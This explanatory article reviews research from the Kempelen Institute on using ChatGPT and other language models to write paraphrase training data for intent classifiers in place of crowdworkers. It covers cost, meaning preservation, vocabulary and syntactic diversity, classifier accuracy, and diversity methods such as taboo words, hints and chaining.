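# The Kempelen Institute's studies of large language models replacing crowdworkers

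## What did crowdworkers do, and how was ChatGPT put in their place?

Since 2023, Jan Cegin and Jakub Simko of the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT) in Bratislava have studied, with Peter Brusilovsky of the University of Pittsburgh and other colleagues, whether large language models can write the training text that crowdworkers used to write for pay. Large language models are the programs that generate text in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Crowdworkers earn a small sum per small task, usually online, on marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. For their first study, Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky repeated a 2020 crowdsourcing experiment with ChatGPT in place of the workers.

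### Many wordings of one request

One bank customer might ask a chatbot "What is my savings account balance?" while another asks "How much money do I have in my savings account?" Both questions have the same intent, or purpose, and sorting sentences by intent is called intent classification. The program that sorts them, the classifier, is trained on sentences already labelled with the correct intent. Developers often start with a general text model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on those labelled sentences.

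Customers phrase requests in ways the developers never thought of. If nearly every training sentence for this intent contains the word "balance", the classifier may depend on that word and misclassify a question like "How much money do I have?" So the training set needs many different wordings of each request.

*Dynamic Word Recommendation to Obtain Diverse Crowdsourced Paraphrases of User Utterances* (Yaghoub-Zadeh-Fard, Benatallah and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual way of collecting paraphrases. Someone supplies a sentence that captures the intent, called the seed, and other people reword it. The two savings questions above are a seed and a possible paraphrase of it from *Outlier Detection for Improved Data Quality and Diversity in Dialog Systems* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019). Because the paraphrase keeps the seed's meaning, it also keeps its label, so the training set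 grows without anyone labelling new sentences from scratch. Making new training examples from existing ones in this way is called data augmentation.

Crowdworkers are good at preserving the meaning of a seed sentence when they paraphrase it, but they tend to reuse its words. Yaghoub-Zadeh-Fard and colleagues attribute this to priming, the psychological effect by which a recent stimulus shapes the next response. A developer who pays for a hundred paraphrases may therefore get only small variations on one sentence.

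### The 2020 experiment and its taboo words

One remedy is to forbid the obvious words. Larson, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Feature Mining for Constraint-Based Data Collection to Increase Data Diversity*, tried this on ten personal finance intents, including asking for a balance, finding out opening hours and ordering checks. Each intent had three seeds. A worker on Mechanical Turk saw one seed, wrote five paraphrases of it and received $0.05 for each.

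The collection ran in three rounds. In the first, every worker was told to rephrase the seed. The second and third rounds each ran two modes in parallel. The plain mode kept the same instruction, and the taboo mode added a list of words to avoid. The online form rejected any paraphrase that contained a listed word.

The researchers chose taboo words by how strongly they indicated an intent, not by frequency alone. After a round, they trained a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that looks only at which words a sentence contains and weights each word by how strongly it indicates each intent. They then banned three new words for each intent, taking the highest-weighted words above a minimum frequency of five. For the balance intent, the second round banned "balance", "have" and "in", and workers wrote sentences such as "what amount of currency do i own". The third round also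 banned "dollars", "quantity" and "amount", and workers wrote "i got how much money".

Larson and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a text model from Google, on the data from each mode and tested it on the data from the others. After training on plain-mode data, BERT correctly sorted 99.3% of plain-mode test sentences but only 83.6% of taboo-mode ones. After training on taboo-mode data, it correctly sorted 99.0% and 97.6%, respectively. The 97.6% somewhat overstates the benefit of taboo mode, since a classifier usually does best on sentences collected in the same way as its training data. A fairer test used a third collection, with no banned words, for which workers had paraphrased unusual sentences from earlier rounds. On this collection, BERT's accuracy was 89.7% after taboo-mode training and 83.2% after plain-mode training. Test data collected in a different way or from a different source than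 the training data are called out-of-distribution data, and the KInIT studies use "robustness" to mean a classifier's accuracy on such data.

The KInIT group also reused a second experiment from the same paper. Larson and colleagues drew seeds from five published collections of requests, on subjects from flight booking to music, and asked workers to paraphrase them with zero, two, four or six taboo words. On the flight-booking requests, BERT's accuracy fell from 88.2% to 55.0% with two taboo words, which suggests that the classifier had relied heavily on a few familiar expressions. Six taboo words increased the workers' vocabulary from 946 to 1,345 different words in one collection, but only from 409 to 432 in another. The bans also led to some sentences that customers are unlikely to type. One worker, who couldn't use "tires" or "change", asked when the car needed new shoes. After reviewing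 the banking sentences, the researchers suggested that two taboo words might be enough.

### ChatGPT takes the workers' place

The KInIT project began with Cegin's doctorate, which he started in 2021 to study how people and machines could create labelled data together, according to KInIT's *Ján Čegiň has successfully defended his thesis on LLM-based data augmentation*. His first result was a crowdsourcing game, which Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky presented in 2022 in *A Game for Crowdsourcing Adversarial Examples for False Information Detection*. Players received a false tweet about Covid and reworded it until an automatic detector classified it as true, without changing what the tweet claimed. Texts that fool a classifier in this way are called adversarial examples and are useful as extra training data.

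Simko recalls in *Supervisor's review of the dissertation* that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT immediately raised the question of what would become of human computation, the practice of giving people the steps that computers do badly. Cegin responded by taking a crowdsourcing task with known results and replacing the workers with a language model.

Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2023), in *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification*, call their study a quasi-replication. They kept the original study's ten intents, thirty seeds, three rounds and two modes. On 5 May 2023 they sent their requests through OpenAI's programming interface (API) to gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, the 1 March 2023 version of the model then behind ChatGPT. Each request opened with a system message giving the model its role: "You are a crowdsourcing worker that earns a living through creating paraphrases."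 The prompt was "Rephrase an original question or statement 5 times", followed by the seed. In taboo mode, the prompt also listed words to avoid, three in the second round and six in the third.

Some settings controlled how much the output varied. The temperature, which governs how much randomness goes into the choice of each next word, stood at 1. A presence penalty of 1.5 made the model less likely to repeat words it had already used. The penalty works inside a single response, so it pushes the five paraphrases in one list apart but does nothing to stop two separate lists from containing the same sentence. The researchers asked for 13 separate responses per seed. That fixes the size of a round:

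10 intents × 3 seeds × 13 responses × 5 paraphrases = 1,950 paraphrases.

The researchers ran one first round shared by both modes and two further rounds in each mode, for a total of five such batches, or 9,750 paraphrases. As in 2020, they combined the batches into a plain dataset and a taboo dataset, each containing the shared first round and its own two further rounds (5,850 paraphrases per dataset). They also gave the same task to Falcon-40B, an openly available model, which had much more trouble following the instructions.

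The replication differs from the original in a few ways. In their sample instructions, Larson and colleagues ask workers to imagine talking to a device such as Amazon's Alexa. The ChatGPT prompt omits this, so the model may have lacked a cue to write the way people speak. The workers' form blocked taboo words immediately, whereas Cegin and colleagues let ChatGPT answer freely and then deleted any paraphrases that contained taboo words.

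The most consequential change was that Cegin and colleagues reused the 2020 lists of taboo words instead of deriving new ones from ChatGPT's output, so that people and model would face the same restriction. This makes the comparison cleaner, but ChatGPT had to avoid the words that crowdworkers had overused, which may not be the ones it overuses itself. The set-up therefore probably understates how much taboo words can help a language model. A later KInIT study examined taboo words again, with several models.

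In the second experiment, the researchers reused the 2020 seeds from the five published collections and ran four rounds on each, with zero, two, four and six taboo words. Classifiers trained on the resulting text did about as well as those trained on the workers' text, or better, which is why the price difference attracted attention.

### What the paraphrases cost

Cegin and colleagues compared the $0.05 that a worker earned per paraphrase with the $0.002 that OpenAI charged at the time per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words).

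| | Human paraphrases | Cost | ChatGPT paraphrases | Cost | Price ratio per paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking intents | 10,050 | about $500 | 9,750 | about $0.50 | about 1,000 to 1 |
| Five published collections | 13,680 | about $680 | 26,273 | about $2.50 | about 525 to 1 |
| Both | 23,730 | about $1,180 | 36,023 | about $3 | about 600 to 1 |

Each sentence cost five cents from a worker and roughly eight thousandths of a cent from ChatGPT, a ratio of about 600 to 1. The total bills differed by a factor of about 400, because ChatGPT wrote 50% more sentences than the workers.

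The $3 covers only API fees. One of the authors checked whether each ChatGPT paraphrase kept the seed's meaning, using a small purpose-built web application that showed the seed, but nobody estimated the cost of that time. The human figure also leaves out checking, which Larson and colleagues did by hand, but including it would raise the ChatGPT figure proportionally far more. If checking costs one cent per sentence, which buys 2.4 seconds of work at $15 an hour, a human paraphrase costs six cents and a ChatGPT paraphrase just over one. This reduces ChatGPT's cost advantage from a factor of 600 to a factor of about 6.

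That is still a large saving, but the headline ratio applies only if the user reads none of the output or just a sample of it. Not reading all of it may be reasonable for this task, because the author found no ChatGPT paraphrase that changed its seed's meaning. With Falcon-40B, about a quarter of the sentences left after automatic filtering failed the same check.

### Why workers from 2020 make a good yardstick

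The workers in the original experiment wrote their paraphrases at least two years before ChatGPT existed, so they could not have used it, whereas workers hired in 2023 might have.

For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts around 1 June 2023. They ran the results through a detector that they had trained on older human summaries and on summaries by ChatGPT. The detector marked 46% of the new summaries as machine-written at a 50% confidence threshold, and 33% at a 98% threshold. Cegin and colleagues cite this range as evidence that the threat to crowdsourcing had already arrived. However, the study covered only 46 summaries by 44 people, and workers had good reason to use a chatbot because the task was tedious for a person and easy for a machine.

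Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) published a larger follow-up within weeks, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*. They gave the same kind of task to workers on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers, and estimated that around 30% used a language model. The share fell to about 16% when they asked workers not to use one and showed them the abstract as an image that they could not copy. The machine-written summaries also resembled one another more than the human ones did. If workers used ChatGPT without saying so in a comparison like the KInIT group's, human text would therefore look less varied than it is, and closer to the model's.

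Newer estimates vary much more. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with their 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026, instead of using a text detector. The workers all used ChatGPT weekly and had donated their histories. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the submissions, although 68% of the workers had used it for at least one. The count excludes help from other chatbots, which three quarters of these workers also used.

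In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short opinion survey on two platforms and looked for suspicious copying and pasting and for workers' own admissions. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. These figures are rough because each platform had only about fifty participants, and some of the admissions may have come from people clicking at random, but sampling error cannot explain a gap that large.

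These results are compatible because the 1% is an average over every kind of study on a well-run platform, including many where a chatbot saves no effort, while the high figures come from writing tasks or from Mechanical Turk. Paraphrasing for a classifier is purely a writing task, and the 2020 workers came from Mechanical Turk. Their instruction also needs hardly any editing to serve as a ChatGPT prompt, as the replication showed. A crowd hired on Mechanical Turk today for the same job would probably submit a lot of machine-written text, so the 2020 sentences are hard to replace.

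## Was ChatGPT's data as good as the crowdworkers' data?

ChatGPT did at least as well as the crowdworkers on the measures that Cegin and colleagues chose. Its paraphrases kept the meaning of the seed sentences and varied more than the workers' did, and classifiers trained on them were about as accurate as those trained on the workers' paraphrases. The accuracy result is more reliable than the variety result, which may be partly due to the length of ChatGPT's sentences.

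### Meaning and tone

One author checked ChatGPT's paraphrases and discussed borderline cases with the other authors, and every paraphrase passed. The researchers report no comparable figure for the crowdworkers' sentences, so the check shows that ChatGPT was reliable but not that it was more reliable than the crowdworkers.

The standard was also lenient. About 5% of the paraphrases sounded odd, usually because they were very formal. A request for the bank's phone number became a request for "the telephone directory of my financial establishment". A question about opening hours became "At what moment do the bank employees arrive to commence their workday?" Staff may arrive well before the bank opens, so a second reader might have rejected that paraphrase.

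In *Using large language models to test voice user interfaces*, Guglielmi, Spina and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter standard to paraphrases of spoken commands for 40 Alexa apps. Two people judged each paraphrase and accepted it only if a user might realistically say it to get the same result. For example, they rejected "expunge from favorites collection" as a rewording of "delete from favorites". With a prompt that the researchers had improved, 79.5% of GPT-4's paraphrases passed. In an earlier study that used the same procedure, 58.7% of GPT-3.5's paraphrases passed with a basic prompt.

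The two judges initially disagreed about 18% of the GPT-4 sentences, so a single reader's verdict can depend a good deal on taste. But strict judging probably doesn't fully explain why these figures fall short of a perfect score. The Alexa researchers kept asking GPT-4 for more paraphrases until it produced no new ones, which brings in weaker sentences. A seed phrase as short as "get started" is also easy to misread.

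ChatGPT used no slang or ungrammatical forms in the banking paraphrases, although real customers use both. Cegin and colleagues suspected that the cause was either the system message, which described the model as a paid paraphraser, or the vocabulary of formal documents. They did not try other prompts. The prompt may well have mattered, since GPT-4, given examples and a description of the app, paraphrased "get started" as "let's kick off the game".

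Still, some other model-written text varies little in style. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares essays by people and by language models on the same topics. The average distance in meaning between two essays was almost identical, at 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models, but the average distance in style was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models.

ChatGPT also didn't vary names. If a seed contained "NY", every paraphrase kept "NY" instead of using "New York", whereas the workers handled such alternatives well. This matters for requests to book flights or play music, where people often use a short or alternative name, but hardly matters for a question about a bank balance.

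### Repeated sentences and banned words

ChatGPT repeated itself more than the workers did. In plain mode, 610 of its 5,850 sentences were exact duplicates (10%), compared with 442 of the workers' 6,091 (7%). In the taboo dataset, the shares were 3% for ChatGPT and 1% for the workers. A duplicate costs almost nothing at ChatGPT's prices, but duplicates should become more common as a developer requests more paraphrases of one seed. Cegin and colleagues did not look for the point where further requests stop being worthwhile. They acknowledge that a large enough crowd could produce more variety than ChatGPT once the model starts repeating itself.

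The model also used words the prompt had banned. With three taboo words, 167 of 1,950 paraphrases contained at least one of them, and with six the number rose to 331. The 2020 data can't show whether the workers did better, because it leaves out any sentence that contained a taboo word.

Falcon-40B, the openly available model, did far worse with the same prompts and settings. After removing duplicates, sentences with taboo words and invalid paraphrases, the researchers had 2,897 of 5,850 sentences left in plain mode and 1,646 of 5,850 in taboo mode. Some of the rejected sentences were remarks about being an AI language model. In other cases Falcon answered the seed instead of rewording it, such as replying "Which bank do you mean?" to a question about when the bank is open. The researchers had not adjusted any settings for Falcon, and they left it out of the accuracy tests.

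A later small model with downloadable weights, gpt-oss-20B, did not have that weakness. On ten of the Alexa apps, Guglielmi and colleagues found that it had a slightly lower acceptance rate than GPT-4 but produced more valid paraphrases in total. Only 14 of the 3,036 sentences they sampled from it were malformed.

### Two measures of variety

Cegin and colleagues measured lexical diversity, or variety of vocabulary, by counting the different words in each dataset. They measured syntactic diversity, or variety of sentence structure, using tree edit distance. A parser, a program that analyses grammar, turns each sentence into a tree that branches into phrases and then words. The distance between two trees is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings needed to turn one into the other.

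Take three short requests:

- Show my balance.
- Check my account.
- Show my current balance.

Together the three requests contain six different words: "show", "my", "balance", "check", "account" and "current". If we ignore the words and compare only the grammatical labels, the first two requests have the same tree, so their distance is 0. "Check my account" therefore adds new words but no new structure. The third request has one extra branch for the adjective "current", so its distance from each of the others is 1. The mean distance is (0 + 1 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67.

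In the study, the researchers calculated the distance between every two paraphrases with the same intent and averaged the results.

| Dataset | Sentences kept | Unique words | Mean tree edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, plain | 5,649 | 946 | 13.7 |
| ChatGPT, plain | 5,170 | 1,218 | 19.0 |
| Falcon-40B, plain | 2,897 | 810 | 14.4 |
| Crowdworkers, taboo | 5,941 | 1,487 | 15.5 |
| ChatGPT, taboo | 5,143 | 1,656 | 18.4 |
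| Falcon-40B, taboo | 1,646 | 643 | 25.9 |

ChatGPT's vocabulary was 29% larger than the workers' in plain mode and 11% larger in taboo mode, and its sentence structures differed more from one another in both modes. But giving the workers taboo words increased vocabulary more than replacing them with ChatGPT in plain mode, with 1,487 different words compared to 1,218.

Taboo words increased ChatGPT's vocabulary by 36% but didn't make its sentence structure more varied, and the mean distance fell slightly from 19.0 to 18.4. Both vocabulary and mean distance rose among the workers. Perhaps ChatGPT swapped a banned word for a synonym and kept the rest of the sentence, while a worker who couldn't write "balance" had to start the sentence differently.

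Falcon's taboo dataset has the highest tree edit distance in the table but the fewest usable sentences, so a high score on this measure does not prove that a dataset is good.

### The effect of longer sentences

ChatGPT's paraphrases were longer on average than the workers', and length can raise both scores. A longer sentence has more room for unusual words. Its syntax tree is also bigger, and a tree with 30 nodes is at least 20 edits away from one with 10, however similar the sentences are otherwise. For example, a writer who sometimes adds "Could you please help me" to a plain request will score as syntactically varied.

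Cegin and colleagues did not correct for length. They ran a significance test on the distances, and ChatGPT's lead was statistically significant, but 5,170 sentences in ten intents yield about 1.3 million pairs. With so many pairs, even a trivial difference would be significant, and the test cannot separate structure from length.

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) warns that conclusions about diversity are unreliable unless they take text length into account. *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity* (2026) shows how length can change the result. It compares machine-written conversations of about 71 sentences with real doctor-patient exchanges of about eight. On one measure of how widely texts varied in meaning, the real exchanges scored higher, 53.0 to 41.5. When the researchers used only eight sentences from each machine-written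 conversation, the machine-written text scored higher, 59.3 to 53.0.

Tree edit distance computed on only the top three layers of each tree would have shown whether ChatGPT rebuilt its sentences or mainly attached extra words to them. *Parameter Efficient Diverse Paraphrase Generation Using Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2024) reports this version alongside the full one. ChatGPT may have mainly attached words, since *Towards Human Understanding of Paraphrase Types in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it can paraphrase by simple additions and deletions but struggles with deeper changes, such as turning a main clause into a subordinate one.

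Extra length can also make training text less realistic. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), synthetic questions averaged 15.7 words, while students' real questions averaged 6.8.

### Other comparisons of human and model text

Later studies do not settle whether models or people write more varied text. In *Quantifying the Risks of LLM- and Tool-assisted Rephrasing to Linguistic Diversity*, Wang and Spitz (2025) had six models rephrase 819 human-written paragraphs from sources such as news, speeches and social media. Total vocabulary shrank by 28.9% with Qwen 2.5 and grew by 4.8% with DeepSeek R-1. It shrank by 2.4% with GPT-4o mini, the model most closely related to the 2023 ChatGPT model. All six models shortened the paragraphs, so the lengthening seen when ChatGPT reworded short banking questions does not occur in every kind of rewording. However, Wang and Spitz compared one rewrite with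 one original, while a developer collecting training data wants dozens of rewordings of the same sentence.

Kendro and Maloney (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, compared texts by 240 people with texts by four ChatGPT models on six aspects of vocabulary. The models differed from the people on all six. GPT-4.5 had a more diverse vocabulary than older models even though it wrote less, but it was among the least human-like. A classifier for customers' requests needs the variety that people produce, which a more diverse vocabulary does not guarantee.

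The trend between model generations is also unclear. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) finds that newer models trained to follow instructions write news text with a much narrower vocabulary and grammar than earlier models, while human news text has stayed stable. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), the models' responses were about three times as long as people's but less diverse, and the human vocabulary grew much faster as more text was added. If the same holds for paraphrases, ChatGPT's lead at around 5,000 sentences could shrink or disappear in a larger collection.

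Which model does better can depend on the measure. In *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (2025), GPT-3.5's paraphrases had a higher ratio of distinct words to total words than GPT-4's, but GPT-4 changed more of the original words.

Unlike the KInIT study, none of these studies compares model and human paraphrases of the same seeds, but they give reason to doubt that the 2023 result holds for language models in general. More diverse data is also not always better training data. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (2024), synthetic data performed worse than human data even on the tasks where it was more diverse. The KInIT group later found, in *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance* (2024), that taboo words increased diversity the most, but classifiers did best when the model had been shown unusual earlier paraphrases as examples,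 a method called hints.

### Accuracy on requests that neither side wrote

To compare accuracy fairly, Cegin and colleagues needed test sentences from a third source. The banking data had none, so they used the five published collections. Facebook's covers questions about routes and traffic, ATIS covers flights, Liu and Snips cover requests such as playing music or checking the weather, and CLINC150 covers a wide mix of subjects. The seeds made up only a small part of each collection, so the rest could serve as out-of-distribution test data.

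ChatGPT produced more usable sentences than the workers, so the researchers cut the larger dataset down before each training run. They fine-tuned BERT ten times on each dataset and averaged the accuracy. They did the same with a support vector machine (SVM), a simpler classifier that weights individual words. For comparison, they also trained both classifiers on the original requests. The table gives accuracy on the original requests in percent.

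| Collection | BERT, crowd data | BERT, ChatGPT data | BERT, original data | SVM, crowd data | SVM, ChatGPT data | SVM, original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 72.65 | 76.53 | 96.60 | 66.72 | 60.39 | 94.65 |
| ATIS | 79.46 | 87.64 | 99.89 | 81.79 | 81.42 | 91.96 |
| Liu | 93.81 | 93.55 | 97.13 | 80.93 | 81.54 | 91.71 |
| CLINC150 | 95.42 | 98.06 | 96.46 | 87.07 | 94.76 | 92.88 |
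| Snips | 98.89 | 99.13 | 98.78 | 98.62 | 97.99 | 97.99 |

With BERT, ChatGPT's data was clearly better on Facebook, ATIS and CLINC150 and about equal on Liu and Snips. The paper's text lists Snips as both a tie and one of the three wins, and omits ATIS. This must be a slip, because the lead is eight points on ATIS but a quarter of a point on Snips, where the confidence intervals overlap. These intervals reflect only the variation between training runs. A new batch of paraphrases or different seeds could move the results further.

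ChatGPT's data did less well with the SVM. It was slightly behind on ATIS and Snips and six points behind on Facebook, though almost eight points ahead on CLINC150. Averaged over the five collections, its advantage was 2.9 points with BERT and about 0.2 with the SVM. The paper's title calls the robustness "comparable", which is fair for the two classifiers taken together. One possible reason for the difference is that BERT has already learned from other text that "commence" and "start" mean much the same, whereas the SVM has only the words in its training set, so formal synonyms would help it less.

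Part of the Facebook deficit came from the researchers' own filter. When they put the deleted taboo-word paraphrases back, the SVM's accuracy rose from 60.39% to 64.59% on Facebook and from 81.54% to 89.93% on Liu. BERT's accuracy rose three points on Facebook and changed little elsewhere. A developer who isn't replicating an experiment has no reason to delete such paraphrases.

BERT was much more accurate after training on original requests than on either set of paraphrases. On Facebook it reached 96.60%, about 20 points more than with either set. On ATIS it reached 99.89%, 12 points more than with ChatGPT's data and 20 more than with the workers'. The original requests had the advantage of coming from the same source as the test data, but other tests in the paper suggest more specifically that the two sets of paraphrases resembled each other far more than either resembled real requests.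 On Facebook, BERT scored 91% on the workers' sentences after training on ChatGPT's, and 93% the other way round. After training on original requests, it scored only 74% on the workers' sentences and 76% on ChatGPT's.

This is probably a limit of paraphrasing itself. Rewording a question about the traffic on one road does not produce the other things that drivers ask about traffic, whoever does the rewording. The limit did not matter on CLINC150 and Snips, where BERT did slightly better with ChatGPT's paraphrases than with original requests. BERT trained on the paraphrases reached 79% of the accuracy it had with the original data on Facebook, 88% on ATIS and 96% or more on the rest. *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), a newer study of intent classification, reported a similar range. Its classifiers trained on synthetic dialogues reached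 between 86% and 93% of the accuracy that human-annotated data gave.

### Had ChatGPT seen the test questions?

Cegin and colleagues raise the possibility that ChatGPT learned from the sentences that later served as the test, since all five collections were public before OpenAI trained it. They searched for matches between the paraphrases and the original requests, ignoring capitals, punctuation and word endings. Over all five collections, they found 17 matches in ChatGPT's text and 83 in the workers' text, and they removed the overlapping sentences before training.

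ChatGPT was evidently not reciting the collections, but the search would miss a subtler advantage. A model that had read thousands of ATIS requests could imitate their typical phrasing without copying any of them, and the workers had no such preparation. Settling the matter would require test requests written after the model's training, and the study had none. Such a test would also match the situation of a developer with a private product, whose customers' requests ChatGPT would not have seen.

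Some intents are much more common than others in the Facebook, ATIS and Liu test data, while the training data had equal numbers of examples for each intent. Overall accuracy on these collections therefore depends heavily on a few common intents, and the eight-point lead on ATIS may come from one or two of them.

The authors also note that they worked only in English, so the results don't show how well ChatGPT would do in languages in which it had less text to learn from. They add that OpenAI can change or withdraw its models, so nobody can count on repeating the study exactly.

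Cegin and colleagues call ChatGPT a viable alternative to human paraphrasing but do not recommend replacing crowdworkers entirely. Because the accuracy results varied between collections, they suggest that a mixture of human and generated paraphrases may work best, with people overseeing the generated ones.

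## Do methods for getting varied text from crowdworkers also work on language models?

Of three methods that researchers had used on crowdworkers, only giving the language model unusual earlier paraphrases as examples reliably helped. It tended to make classifiers slightly more accurate and more consistent. Taboo words enlarged the vocabulary, but neither they nor using unusual paraphrases as new seeds reliably improved accuracy. The evidence comes mainly from *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance*, in which the KInIT group tried all three "diversity incentives" on five language models.

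### One seed and three methods

All three methods start with a batch of paraphrases, which the model writes in response to the base prompt, a plain instruction to rephrase a seed sentence. One seed in the paper's sample prompts is "tell me the fastest way to get home", and the model's paraphrases include "inform me of the quickest route to reach my house" and "what is the swiftest method to arrive at my residence". The methods differ in how they use this first batch.

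To choose taboo words, the researchers follow the 2020 procedure. They train a linear SVM on the first batch and ban the three highest-weighted words for each label, excluding names. In the sample prompt, the banned words are "arrive", "construction" and "house". These lists come from the model's own output, unlike the lists in the 2023 experiment.

Hints and chaining both rely on outliers, the paraphrases least like the rest. To find them, the researchers convert each paraphrase x into an embedding e(x), a list of numbers chosen so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They average the embeddings of all n paraphrases with the same label and measure how far each one lies from that average:

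μ = (e(x₁) + e(x₂) + … + e(xₙ)) / n

distance of x = ‖e(x) − μ‖

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers and the average was (1, 1). A paraphrase at (1, 2) would be at distance 1 from the average, and one at (4, 5) would be at distance √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the second would be the outlier. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but distance is calculated the same way.

An outlier in the example is "please share the most rapid means of getting back to my dwelling". Chaining uses this sentence as the seed for the next round and drops the original from the prompt. Hints keep the original as the seed and list three unusual paraphrases of it as examples, here the "dwelling" sentence and the two quoted earlier.

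### The test on five models

The researchers used five models from 2023. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are from OpenAI, while Llama-2-70B, Platypus-70B and Mistral-7B have downloadable weights. The six English datasets covered customer requests (ATIS and Facebook), news topics (20 News and AG News) and the sentiment of reviews (SST-5 and Yelp). Together, the models and datasets make 30 pairs.

For each pair, the researchers drew six seeds per label and collected a first round of paraphrases with the base prompt. In the second round, they ran the base prompt again alongside each method, and also tried taboo words and hints together. On ATIS, the eight labels gave 48 seeds and 240 paraphrases per round, so each training set had 48 + 240 + 240 = 528 sentences. The seeds and the first round were the same for every method, so a method could change only 240 of the 528 sentences, which probably made the methods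 look more alike than they are.

The researchers repeated the collection five times with new seeds and trained each classifier five times on each dataset, which gave 25 results per method and pair. The classifiers were BERT-large and a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, a model that also wrote paraphrases. The test sentences came from the same collections as the seeds.

The BERT scores are somewhat too high because the researchers tested each classifier repeatedly during training and reported its best test result. A developer without labelled test data could not select a classifier this way. The comparison between methods should be less affected, since the researchers used the same procedure for every method.

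They also ran controls on the three downloadable models, replacing the taboo words with random words from earlier paraphrases and the outliers with random earlier paraphrases. A method that works as intended should beat its control.

### Taboo words increased the vocabulary

Taboo words produced more unique words than the base prompt in all 30 pairs, yet the paper describes the increase as not statistically significant. The researchers used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired measurements by size and calculates how often chance alone would produce a pattern of increases and decreases at least as lopsided. The paper doesn't specify which measurements they paired. If they paired the vocabulary counts from the five collection rounds, the test could not have found a significant difference. Five differences can have 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs, so even five increases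 out of five give a two-sided p-value of 2/32 = 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The increase is almost certainly real. All 30 pairs showed one, which would be very unlikely if taboo words had no effect, even though the pairs are not fully independent because they share models and datasets. The choice of taboo words also mattered. The SVM's words led to a larger vocabulary than random words in 14 of the 18 control pairs and to a similar one in the other four.

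Hints and chaining increased the vocabulary in only about a third of the pairs. They did better on short customer requests than on news articles, perhaps because three long examples make a prompt harder for the model to follow. None of the methods affected meaning. The researchers read half of the paraphrases and found that each one kept its seed's meaning and fit its label.

### Hints improved accuracy

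The table shows accuracy in percent on one collection of customer requests and one of news, averaged over the paraphrases from all five language models.

| Method | BERT, ATIS | Mistral, ATIS | BERT, 20 News | Mistral, 20 News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base prompt | 81.0 | 84.7 | 60.6 | 74.2 |
| Taboo words | 77.0 | 82.7 | 60.8 | 75.2 |
| Hints | 81.8 | 88.3 | 61.3 | 76.4 |
| Chaining | 78.5 | 86.2 | 59.5 | 73.1 |
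| Taboo words and hints | 78.1 | 85.1 | 59.6 | 74.6 |

Hints rank first in every column. Across the whole study, they significantly improved Mistral's accuracy in 14 of the 30 pairs. BERT gained much less. Its average accuracy was higher with hints than with the base prompt in 19 pairs and within a tenth of a point in nine more, but only three of these gains were significant according to the paper's text, and only two according to its summary table.

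If the researchers paired all 25 training runs for these tests, some of the 14 significant results for Mistral may be weaker than they appear, because five classifiers trained on the same sentences are not independent evidence. The results still point in a consistent direction, and the controls support it. With BERT, outliers made better hints than random paraphrases in all 18 control pairs.

Hints also made accuracy more predictable. On ATIS, the standard deviation of Mistral's accuracy fell for the paraphrases from all five language models. With Llama-2's paraphrases, for example, it fell from 12.2 to 5.0 points. This may matter more than the rise in average accuracy, since a developer who collects one dataset and trains one classifier could otherwise get an unusually bad classifier.

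Taboo words did worst on classifying customer requests, the task for which Larson and colleagues had introduced them. On the two collections of customer requests, BERT's accuracy was lower with taboo words than with the base prompt in all ten comparisons, and Mistral's was lower in most. Adding hints to the taboo words did not make up for the loss. On news and reviews, taboo words sometimes helped, but not consistently enough for a developer to rely on them.

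Chaining lowered BERT's accuracy in most pairs. The researchers point to earlier findings that text deteriorates when a language model repeatedly paraphrases its own output. A sentence that already contains "rapid means" and "dwelling" is also a poor starting point for learning how people ask for directions. Hints avoid this problem because the original request stays in the prompt.

Cegin's doctoral thesis is more favourable to chaining than the 2024 paper. Brno University of Technology accepted the thesis, *Strojové učení s aktivním zapojením človeka pro textovou augmentacu v ére LLM*, in November 2025, and KInIT gives the start of its English title as *Machine Learning With Human in the Loop*. According to its abstract, techniques "such as hints and chaining" can improve a model's performance. The 2024 results support this for hints. The best support for chaining comes from Mistral, whose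 average accuracy rose by about 1.5 points on ATIS and two points on SST-5 but fell on 20 News. The 2024 paper concludes that chaining brings no dependable benefit.

### More varied words, but no better classifiers

The method that produced the most varied vocabulary therefore did not produce the best classifiers. The researchers say this differs from earlier crowdsourcing research, in which more diverse training data had been associated with better performance.

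The two studies used different tests, so their results contrast less than they seem to. In the 2020 banking experiment, taboo words improved BERT's accuracy on sentences collected under other rules, but not on ordinary paraphrases. The KInIT test sentences came from the same collections as the seeds, so the study didn't test the situation in which taboo words had been most useful. The KInIT study does show that a developer can't use the number of unique words to predict which training set will work better on ordinary requests.

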